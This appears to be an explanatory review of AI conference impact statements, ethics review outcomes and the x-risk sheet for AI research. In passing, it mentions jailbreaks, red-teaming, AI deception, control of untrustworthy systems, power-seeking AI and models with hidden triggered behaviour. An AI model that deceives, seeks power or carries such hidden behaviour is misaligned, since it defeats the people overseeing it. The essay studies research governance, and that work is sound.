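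| ICLR 2027 | nothing on impact | an optional page, outside the limit | leave it out |
| ACL conferences | a checklist answer | any section of the paper | answer "no" and explain |

### A test for boilerplate

A simple test for boilerplate is whether the text would fit another paper unchanged. ICML (2026) applies the same idea to the lay summary that authors write for the general public if their paper is accepted, advising them not to be so general that the summary "could be any other paper at ICML". The standard impact statement fails this test because it was designed to fit many papers.

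The result of the test depends on which other paper is used for comparison. A warning about bias in training data would not fit a paper on convex optimisation, but it would fit thousands of papers on image classification. Comparing papers on the same subject makes the test stricter. The test also measures only how specific a passage is, not whether it is true or sensible. If a checklist answer only gives a section number, the test should be applied to that section.

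Some published examples illustrate the range. They are not a sample, and they give no idea of how common each kind of answer is.

The emptiest statement is in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents that create their own software tools. Under the heading "Impact Statement", the March 2026 version contains ICML's instructions to authors, including the offer of standard text and the warning about ethics review. Apparently nobody replaced them. This suggests that nobody read the section closely before posting the paper, though it doesn't prove that the authors had no views on impact.

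The answer in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) is vague. The paper analyses how researchers compare survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. The justification describes the work as a benchmark analysis with no "direct links to potential harms". The description is specific to this paper, but the remark about harm would fit most papers that evaluate benchmarks. That remark may well be correct, but doctors use survival models, so choosing the wrong one could affect patients. The answer also names no benefit, though the question covers both benefits and harms.

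The statement in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) is in between. Its authors expected no immediate impact or harm, but pointed to a section that discusses the future risks of tool-learning systems and precautions for research into self-improving ones. Another paper on tool-learning agents could use this answer unchanged, but a paper on medical imaging could not.

The most specific checklist answer accompanies a "no" in *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), which describes AI agents that improve a search ranking system at Meta by proposing changes, writing the code and training the resulting models. Its "Broader Impact" section is mainly about how engineers' jobs will change and who deserves credit for what an agent discovers. In the checklist, Li and colleagues admitted that the section did not discuss risks as concretely, and they listed the missing ones: reward misspecification (giving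 the agent a goal that does not match what its designers want), adaptive overfitting, unsafe model changes, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on users.

This answer is more useful than many "yes" answers because readers learn what is missing. It is also strange, because the authors had material for the missing discussion. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that the agents' main campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, and they report that the new ranking model made the page slower to load, a problem that an agent pursuing only quality would not report. They could have turned either into a paragraph on risk, but the checklist allowed them to acknowledge the omission instead.

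Generic text is sometimes appropriate. When asked whether their research conformed to the NeurIPS code of ethics, Li and colleagues replied that the work "followed the NeurIPS Code of Ethics", and the survival paper has a similar line. Both answers would fit any paper, but a researcher who has followed the code has nothing more to report. Checking whether an answer would fit any paper is useful only where the right answer should differ from one paper to the next.

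### Ethics statements in AI music papers

The most detailed recent count covers AI music, a small field where harms such as copying artists' work are easy to name. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) reviewed statements in three sets of papers and concluded that most of the statements did not engage with the ethical consequences of the research.

The first set came from the 2024 meeting of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of 133 papers, 37 (28%) used it. Their statements averaged 169 words, the same as the 2020 NeurIPS statements. Six reported only institutional review board approval, and two others reported no ethical issue or described where their data came from. That left 29 papers (22% of the total) with some discussion of ethical implications.

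New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), a conference on musical instruments and software, requires a statement. Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks. Many were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, and few went beyond funding and recruiting participants. The guidelines ask for funding sources, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, with only a general invitation to add other ethical context. Authors mostly answered what the conference had asked, so their narrow statements don't show that compulsion produces boilerplate. Some also discussed ethics elsewhere in their papers.

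The third set consisted of 25 prominent papers on music generation from the past five years, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen papers had a statement. The median length was 147 words, and one statement was 1,576 words long.

The harms that authors mentioned differ between the ISMIR papers and the prominent ones:

| Harm | ISMIR 2024 (29 statements) | Prominent papers (13 statements) |
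|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 13 (45%) | 2 (15%) |
| Labour | 8 (28%) | 7 (54%) |
| Bias in general | 7 (24%) | 6 (46%) |
| Bias toward Western music | 5 (17%) | 4 (31%) |
| Climate | 3 (10%) | 0 |

The copyright figures are striking because the prominent papers present the generators that could reproduce somebody's song. In nearly half of their statements (six), the researchers instead assert that they obtained their data legally. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging infringement, and see many of the statements as pre-emptive defences against criticism. The review praises one team for disclosing that it had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify, but the team used its ethics statement to argue that the practice was exempt from copyright rules. Such an argument can be quite specific to a paper without addressing the effects on musicians.

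To show the difference, Barnett and colleagues wrote two ethics statements for their own review. In the ineffective one, which almost any literature review could use, they note that the sample is probably biased, that future work should reduce the bias, and that they obtained the papers legally. In the effective one, they worry that researchers will treat the review's list of harms as a checklist, and that criticising colleagues who wrote no statement may cause discomfort.

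The review has limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. They judged which statements engaged with ethics, did not look for ethical discussion in the body of the ISMIR papers, and chose some of the prominent papers themselves. The third set has only 13 statements, so one more mention of a harm would raise that harm's share by almost eight percentage points. The findings also can't be applied to ICML or NeurIPS, which have different rules and publish work with less obvious victims.

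### What nobody has counted

No one appears to have published a count of how often ICML authors use the standard sentence, which is surprising because counting would be easy. ICML papers are public and the wording is nearly fixed, so a text search that allowed for both versions of the grammar would find most cases. It would be harder to decide how many of those papers had something to discuss. From 2026, researchers could also check whether reviewers objected to the sentence and whether authors then replaced it, because ICML now publishes the submitted version of each accepted paper along with its reviews and the authors' replies.

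The 2020 statements are a poor baseline for judging today's checklist answers. About 10% of NeurIPS papers opted out that year, but authors had no approved wording and started from an empty section. A checklist justification of one or two sentences is bound to be shorter and vaguer than a paragraph, even if the author has thought just as hard, so the examples above don't show that authors have become more careless.

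Language models make it harder to tell from an impact statement whether its author considered the harms it lists. An author can give a model her paper and receive a list of plausible harms specific to it, which would pass the test for boilerplate even if she had considered none of them. Conference rules don't help readers recognise such statements. ICML lets authors use language models for writing, and NeurIPS requires no declaration if they use one only to write, edit or format. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires disclosure for some tasks but only recommends it for drafting parts of a paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a NeurIPS experiment that year in using a model to check what authors write.

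ICLR's disclosure section suggests a better form of standard text. Its template includes what the policy calls a "boilerplate disclosure", but unlike ICML's sentence, it has blanks for the tasks in which the authors used AI. It also has a prompt to elaborate. Authors can't complete it truthfully without writing something about their own work.

### What an author gains and loses

Writing a specific statement may improve an author's research. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports on 15 industry researchers who tried a template for working through the possible harms of their projects. Fourteen thought it could help them draft an impact statement for a paper, 11 found that it added value to the research process, and 12 agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them,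 to consider negative impacts. Some said it had led them to new research directions. The group was small, and its members had only just been given the template and may have been polite about it, but their answers suggest that the exercise can be useful to researchers who have help and take it seriously.

The professional rewards are much less certain. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs promised guidance telling reviewers to reward authors who were candid about limitations and negative impacts. The 2026 template's guidelines on limitations still include an assurance that reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty, but its guidelines on broader impacts do not. So authors have little reason to expect a higher score for a thoughtful paragraph on misuse.

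The drawbacks are easier to see. At NeurIPS the paragraph takes up space in the main text that could go to results. At ICML it doesn't reduce that space, but it still takes time to write, usually just before a deadline. As in 2020, a vivid account of misuse may also get the paper flagged for ethics review. Company researchers also risk having a lawyer or journalist read the statement as an admission. The music papers are consistent with this, although Barnett and colleagues had no direct evidence of what the companies' researchers had considered and left out.

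Authors can use the standard sentence without consequence unless somebody flags the paper. If flags are still anywhere near as rare as they were at NeurIPS in 2020, ICML's warning will worry few authors. It could still work well, because it should worry those whose work could cause harm. An author with a proof about convergence rates can use the sentence safely, but one with a new method for identifying faces in crowds ought to expect questions. The arrangement depends on reviewers noticing papers like the face-identification one, since the author has an incentive to hope that they won't.

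### Is the standard sentence more honest?

There is a good case for allowing ICML's standard sentence that nothing in particular needs highlighting. If a conference requires every theorist to discuss society, some will invent remote consequences that they don't believe in. Readers from outside the field can't easily tell these from serious warnings, and have to read a paragraph to find out that it contains nothing. They can recognise ICML's sentence at once, and an author who has thought about the question for a minute and found nothing to highlight can use it truthfully.

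The sentence is also more modest than the flat denials of harm that some authors wrote in 2020, since authors who use it acknowledge that their work may have many consequences. Answering "n/a" at NeurIPS is closer to a flat denial, because the guidelines define it to mean the work has no societal impact. For a foundational paper, a "no" with a reason is often more accurate, but authors know that the organisers generally prefer a yes.

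As with the bare opt-outs of 2020, readers can't tell whether an author who uses the standard sentence thought about the paper's impact. Requiring authors to speculate has one advantage here. An author who must write something about a face-recognition method will find it awkward to leave out surveillance, and anyone who looks will notice if she does. The standard sentence lets her avoid the subject entirely.

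For papers on general methods and theory, the permitted sentence probably loses very little information, because a fuller statement would mostly be guesswork. For work with a direct route to harm, it loses a good deal, and ICML already asks those authors for more in its research ethics rules. Requiring a reason, even half a sentence on why nothing needs highlighting, would distinguish the two kinds of paper with almost no extra work for theorists. NeurIPS asks for such a reason on its checklist, but the survival-benchmark answer shows that authors can give one and still reveal very little.

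## Have impact statements and ethics reviews changed what researchers do?

Conference rules could affect what authors write, how they carry out and release a study, and which topics they work on. Changes in the text are the easiest to find, because anyone can compare papers from before and after a rule. Showing that a rule changed how researchers carried out a study requires several versions of the same project, or a record of what its authors decided and why. A change of topic is the hardest to show, because readers can rarely tell from published papers what the authors would otherwise have worked on.

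NeurIPS made its rule harder to evaluate by applying it to every submission at once in 2020, which left no control group of similar authors who were exempt. Authors at other conferences are a poor substitute, because many of them submit to NeurIPS too. Comparing years is not much better, because machine learning changed so fast after 2020. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) mentions that NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees that year to test how consistent its reviewing was. Conferences could have tested impact statements with a similar experiment, for example by requiring them from a random half of authors, but none seems to have done so.

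### The effect on the text

The rule clearly changed what authors wrote, and the best evidence comes from the year NeurIPS relaxed it. In 2020, about nine in ten accepted papers attempted an impact statement. In 2021, a checklist question replaced the compulsory section. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 33%, and in some of those the authors only denied that their work had any negative impact. They also read a dozen of the remaining papers and found no discussion that the search had missed.

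Some authors may have thought that a checklist answer was enough, but a fall from nine in ten to one in three within a year is hard to explain except by the change of rule. Most authors had evidently written their 2020 statements because NeurIPS required them, and one year of doing so did not make it a habit.

The 2021 statements also show that authors who wrote about harm rarely reported doing anything about it. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements. In 26 (11%) the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2%) they had put one into practice. In one of those five, they acknowledged the environmental impact of training large models and pointed to their own algorithm, which needs much less computation. A faster algorithm is an ordinary goal in machine learning, so they would probably have developed it even if nobody had asked about harm.

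Liu and colleagues suspect that writing impact statements could even backfire. As in 2020, many authors attributed the danger to users, data or deployments beyond their control, and writing this repeatedly may strengthen their belief that the consequences are other people's responsibility. This is plausible, but the statements can't confirm it because they don't show how authors' beliefs changed.

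### Ethics review at NeurIPS, 2020 to 2022

Ethics reviews can affect a study more directly, because the organisers can make acceptance conditional on a change. In 2020 a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. In *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, the author could not tell why the chairs had rejected the four papers, and warned of a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers for their questions or results.

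In 2021 NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, whatever its chances of acceptance. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The chairs conditionally accepted eight of these and later confirmed all eight. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, reviewers flagged ten papers, and the organisers rejected one partly on ethical grounds.

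The number of flags rose in 2022, but clear problems remained uncommon, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, and the ethics chairs found no apparent issue in 103 of them. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs confirmed issues in 31 of 81 flagged papers. They judged four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance and left the decision to that track's chairs.

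| Year and track | Papers | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main track | 265 flagged | 8 | 1 |
| 2021, datasets | 10 flagged | not reported | 1 (in part) |
| 2022, main track | 419 flagged | not reported | not reported |
| 2022, datasets | 81 flagged | 4 recommended for one or the other | |

Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Among the 882 submissions that went to two committees, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. When two ethics reviewers assessed the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Bengio and colleagues report that some technical reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the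 results were poorly presented. Reviewers also missed papers on surveillance and papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search.

In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethical concerns, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The chairs rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, so the gap more likely arose because reviewers tended to flag papers they already thought were weak.

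The organisers saw signs of progress in later figures. NeurIPS (2023) reports that the share of flagged submissions in the datasets track fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023, and the ethics chairs took this to mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The track had also more than doubled in size, so its authors and reviewers were not the same group as the year before. In the main track, where the numbers are much larger, the rate hardly moved, from 3.5% to 3.2%. (The 2022 totals in this comparison are 362 and 112, slightly different from those Luccioni and colleagues gave.)

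The reviews may also have influenced organizations outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, the AI company DeepMind and Stanford University launched ethics reviews of their own projects and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Stanford's review takes place at the funding stage, so it can reach researchers before they have collected any data. However, as chairs, they were describing the influence of their own process, and they didn't say what these internal reviews had changed.

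### What ethics reviewers asked for

Most ethics reviewers asked authors to write more. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended identifying or discussing an issue in 49 reviews (51%) and taking a step toward reducing it in 26 (27%), though that step could be just a fuller discussion of possible safeguards. They suggested adding material in 64 reviews (67%) and removing something in six (6%). One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" the ethical concerns, but should be able to explain how those concerns affected the value of their model.

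A few requests went further. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. Another asked a team to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The team promised to replace it and said they had used it only because an earlier paper had. This is about the clearest case on record of an ethics review changing how researchers did a study, though the change was easy because the team had no particular attachment to the dataset.

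Other reviewers excused authors for problems common in their subfield. In 14 reviews, they described a paper's issue as part of a larger one, and some used this to argue against rejection. One reviewer wrote that two large image collections were already well established, so a single set of authors should not have to answer for their use. This reasoning is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer follows it, nobody has to answer for problems the subfield shares.

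Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. They also defended their work by pointing to its benefits (15 replies), limiting when people should use it (12), and correcting the reviewer (11). This sample probably makes authors look more receptive than they were, because it includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected ones, whose reviews are not public. Bengio and colleagues put the reply rate for all ethics reviews that year at 31%, about half the rate in the public sample.

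Authors saw their technical scores before the ethics reviews arrived. When a paper was accepted conditionally, the conference checked that its authors had made the changes they promised. For other accepted papers, it trusted authors to do so, and it had no way to enforce changes to rejected papers.

### What happened to flagged papers after rejection

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed rejected papers to see whether authors acted on reviewers' ethical objections once the reviewers had lost their influence. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of papers it rejects. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, with 107 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The 2021 data contained no public flags. Of the flagged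 papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors, which makes later versions harder to find. Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity, read the 601 best matches alongside the flagged submissions, and concluded that 446 were later versions.

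For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned the case to one of five categories. They mainly distinguished what a paper's authors wrote about a concern from what those authors did about it. A change counted as rhetorical if the authors only lengthened the discussion of harm, added a limitation, or made a more modest claim. Changes to procedures covered consent, oversight, and access to or release of the work. Changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations, and experimental design.

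| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors did not change the methods and procedures that the reviewer had objected to. In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as removing identifying information, restricting access to data, obtaining consent or institutional review board approval, and adding safety evaluations.

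Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases to find out why authors behaved this way. While reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but they left these concessions out of the later version of the paper. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or a 5. An author who wants the next conference to accept that paper has good reason to work on the technical complaints first.

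They also invited the 25 corresponding authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. None described the flag as a reason to change the direction of their research. One called the later versions "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and thought that reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another compared reviewing to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

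The remaining interviewee is harder to classify. After reviewers concentrated on one aspect of the project, the team cut that aspect, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Yet the interviewee, who accepted some of the concerns as fair, thought the central criticism was about presentation and described peer review as "an editorial process". Three interviews are too few to show how most authors think, and people who agree to discuss a rejected paper may differ from those who don't.

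The share of flags that change research could be higher than 17%, most obviously because that figure misses abandoned projects. Nishi and colleagues found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Some of those authors may have given up because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Others had perhaps not published yet, or had changed the paper so much that the search missed it. Some flags will also have been mistaken, and authors were right to ignore those. If a third of ICLR's flags were groundless, roughly as at NeurIPS in 2021, about a quarter of the justified flags would have been followed by a change.

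The true share could also be lower. Researchers routinely add data and evaluations between submissions, so some of the 76 teams would probably have made the same changes anyway, and the study has no comparison group of resubmitted papers without flags. In six of the 25 review histories, the authors had already been following the practice in question, so a later version can look more careful when only the description has improved. The sorting also required judgement. Four researchers shared the work and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed.

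A reviewer's flag also differs from an impact statement because it is an outsider's objection to a specific paper whose acceptance is still undecided. Authors write impact statements themselves, mostly in under two hours according to Abuhamad and Rheault. If fewer than one in five of the later versions of flagged papers show a relevant change to the research, statements should change finished studies even less often. One possible advantage of statements is that authors know about them in advance and can plan a project with them in mind, but the ICLR data can't show whether anyone does.

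### Did researchers choose other topics?

Prunkl and colleagues hoped that writing impact statements would produce a generation of researchers who thought about the impacts of their work and chose their research accordingly. Any such effect would be gradual, and the best place to look for it is the topics of conference papers.

Safety research has grown. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. A paper counted as safety research only if one of its main goals was to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems. The share of such papers rose from 0.5% (34 papers) in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, then to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025.

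The timing of the growth in safety papers doesn't fit the 2020 rule very well. Machine learning projects often take less than a year, so if writing a statement had sent many researchers toward safety, their papers should have started appearing in 2021 and 2022. Most of the growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it was concentrated in work on similar models. Interpretability accounts for 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. Silva found that the field shifted over time from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. The more extreme dangers received little attention, with only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

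If impact statements had redirected researchers, one might expect to see more work on bias and privacy, which authors wrote about much more often in 2020. Silva classifies most of this work as ethics, and the share of ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout. Their number still rose nearly fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, because the conferences grew. Without the rule, the share might have fallen as many people moved into language models, but nobody can tell from these figures.

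The size of the trend depends on how safety research is defined. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts for keywords and included work on discrimination, harmful content and factual errors. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Meanwhile, generative AI went from about 15% of papers to about 50%, so safety research grew quickly but much more slowly than generative AI, which it mostly studies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also use a wider definition than Silva. They counted almost as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959), while Silva's data include about twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

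These counts also lack a proper baseline. Silva's begins in 2020. NeurIPS announced the rule that February, when many authors were already well into their projects, so the year gives a rough starting level but no earlier trend. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count begins two years later. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) goes back slightly further and finds that the number of responsible AI papers at leading conferences has risen every year since 2019, reaching 1,278 in 2024. That growth began before the rule, so the rule can't have started it, although it could have added to it.

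The growth also has other explanations. Language models created new problems to study, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are easy to test and publish on. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers choose risks on which they expect quick progress, and that academics tend to follow the AI industry, which has the money and computing power and hires away technical talent with very high pay. They also list regulation and companies' commercial interests. These factors are largely their own impressions, which they did not test. Silva emphasises the influence of AI companies, government safety institutes and nonprofits, which now decide which risks researchers build benchmarks for. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2024 would have had many reasons to work on safety that were unrelated to impact statements.

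Interviews could provide more direct evidence, but there seems to be no published account of a researcher dropping or choosing a project because a conference required an impact statement. The closest account comes from the industry researchers who said that a template for thinking through harms had led them to new research directions, and they had much more help than conference authors get. Prunkl and colleagues asked conferences to publish data on how well the requirement worked, but the measures they suggested (the quality of statements, the influence of employers and the attitudes of the community) would not have recorded a change of topic.

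No study isolates the effect of impact statements on what researchers work on, and the growth of safety research is easy to explain without them. They could still have had a small effect. If the NeurIPS requirement had doubled the safety papers in Silva's 2020 count, it would have added 34 papers, too few to notice beside the 702 that the field added between 2024 and 2025.

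## What does an x-risk sheet ask?

Conference rules let authors decide which effects on society to discuss, so a safety paper can pass review without anyone asking whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed the x-risk sheet to address this question in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The sheet has fifteen questions, seven with a written answer and eight with a box to tick. It appears in an appendix to a longer guide, which explains the ideas about risk behind the questions. Most of these ideas come from industries that operate dangerous systems, such as chemical plants.

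### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The guide breaks the risk from any one source of danger into three parts:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common the danger is, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A company can reduce the risk from a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building the plant far from towns, or giving its workers protective clothing. The equation is useful mainly as a reminder that there are several places to intervene. It isn't meant for calculation, because the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction".

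Hendrycks and Mazeika sort safety research by whether it reduces vulnerability, exposure to hazards, or the hazards themselves. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping models withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring reduces exposure by helping people notice hazards. Alignment research tries to make the models themselves less hazardous, for example by making them honest. Systemic safety, their term for work that includes using AI to improve computer security and political decisions, can reduce all three.

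They then extend the equation to allow for recovery:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

A town can recover from a chemical leak, but if people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. The risk equation divides by ability to cope, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of such permanent events is "limitlessly great". But the equation can't help a researcher choose between existential hazards, because dividing by zero makes them all infinitely risky, whether their probability is one in ten or one in a billion. It is more useful as a reason to concentrate on prevention, since nobody could repair the damage afterwards.

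### Nines of reliability

The guide measures reliability in "nines". If an event succeeds with probability *p*, it has *k* nines of reliability, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that avoids disaster with probability 90% has one nine, and one that avoids it with probability 99.99% has four. The number can be fractional. At 98%, the chance of failure is 0.02, whose base-10 logarithm is about −1.7, so the system has about 1.7 nines.

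The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested this unit for safety in *Nines of Safety* (2021). He pointed out that raising a success rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.3 nines because it halves the failure rate, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.01. He also showed that repeating a risky activity *n* times removes about log₁₀ *n* nines if the repetitions are independent.

Suppose an AI system has four nines of safety on any given day, which means a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. Over a year, the chance of disaster is 3.6%, or 1.4 nines of safety, about 2.6 fewer than for a single day. Over ten years, the chance is about 31%.

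Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that most systems eventually become reliable enough, but that systems posing an existential risk never do, because a permanent failure "cannot be tolerated even once". If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, one more nine of reliability makes them ten times rarer, and civilization lasts ten times longer on average. In the example above, the average wait for a disaster would rise from about 27 years to about 274. They conclude that the returns from adding nines do not diminish steeply.

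That conclusion depends on the time horizon. Over the next ten years, a fifth nine would cut the chance of disaster in the example by 27 percentage points, but a sixth would cut it by only about three. The returns stay high only for someone who gives full weight to the distant future. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the constant rate is a simplification, and it fits poorly with a technology that changes every few months.

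Nines add up when safeguards are independent. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99%, or two nines, if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the same attacks defeat both, the second adds nothing. The guide recommends "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, and the layers help most when they differ from one another.

The engineers the guide borrows from are more sceptical of such figures. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out the lessons of Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents in automated systems whom Hendrycks and Mazeika also cite. One of them is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can work as its designers intended every time and still kill someone. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators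 found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

This is a strong objection to counting the nines of a single component. Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that *p* should describe the whole system, including the people who operate it, but nobody knows that value, especially for a catastrophe that has never happened. The x-risk sheet avoids the problem because it doesn't require *k* or any other number.

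### Why indirect contributions count

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to expect every safety paper to explain which failure it prevents and how that failure would have led to disaster. Older methods of studying accidents looked for a root cause that set off a sequence of events, but accidents in complicated organisations usually have many causes that reinforce one another. A researcher who has to trace a direct path from her paper to a catastrophe will overlook causes that contribute indirectly.

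After the Tesla crash, the company's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged while using Autopilot. The investigators agreed that both drivers had made mistakes, but also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe, again citing Leveson, reports more generally that people who look for a chain of events tend to find technical faults and operator errors and miss the conditions that made them likely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the same approach to AI, treating the social and organisational practices of the people who develop and deploy a system as hazards in their own right.

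Hendrycks and Mazeika call contributions of this kind diffuse effects. They rate safety culture highest, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who build a system. Leveson described it as "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Other diffuse effects include cheaper safety features, which developers are more likely to include, better monitoring tools, which can keep operators from ignoring alarms, and larger budgets for safety teams. Early work can matter even if a later method replaces it. The guide cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

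The argument about causes is sound, but it makes the test easier to pass. Four of the five example sheets in the guide list safety culture among the paper's diffuse effects. Almost any safety paper could claim this, so the answer is boilerplate unless the author explains how the paper will change attitudes. Researchers who don't have to state a direct link can also drift toward problems that have little to do with catastrophe.

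A reader who commented on *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a post that applies the same ideas to the whole research field, questioned whether systems theory applies to an intelligence above the human level, since people developed it for systems that humans build and run. The reader also doubted that gradual improvement could help if the first serious mistake killed everyone. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a partial answer in the guide's appendix, where they argue that complex systems that work have always evolved from simpler ones that worked, and that nobody can predict every failure by theory alone. This is a good reason to practise on today's models, but it is less reassuring about failures that appear only in much more capable ones.

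### Questions 1 to 8: long-term impact

The first eight questions ask whether the work will make future AI systems safer. Question 1 asks for an overview of how the work is intended to reduce existential risk. Authors should anticipate plausible objections or say what would change their minds, which NeurIPS never asked for.

Question 2 asks for direct effects, the hazards, vulnerabilities or ways of failing that the work itself addresses. The guide's long list of examples includes AI weapons, dishonest or power-seeking AI, and models with hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. Question 3 asks for diffuse effects, with suggestions that include audits, whistleblowers and competition between companies. Asking about the two separately lets an author admit that her work prevents no particular disaster and still explain why it helps.

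Question 4 asks for a future scenario in which the research could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". Authors who can't think of one may instead describe a scenario in which the work would be highly beneficial. This is meant to separate research that could avert a catastrophe from research that is merely useful. However, the guide's definition of existential risk also covers dangers that need not involve sudden death, such as a regime that permanently imposes its values, or humanity handing so much over to machines that it can no longer govern itself. A researcher working on either might have to answer the fallback question even though her subject is an existential risk.

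Questions 5 to 8 are boxes, and a tick in any of them is a reason to doubt that the work will matter.

Box 5 concerns fragile results. Authors tick it if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on training settings. Hendrycks and Mazeika give untested ideas a low expected value because plausible ideas are abundant in machine learning.

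Box 6, on problem difficulty, is the hardest to understand. It asks whether it is implausible that any practical system could ever markedly outperform humans at the task. If people are nearly perfect at a task, an AI system that reaches human level will presumably be good at it too, so research on it today may turn out to be unnecessary.

Box 7 asks whether the approach strongly depends on hand-designed features, expert supervision or human reliability. One reason for the question is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power overtake those built on human expertise. The other is Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable."

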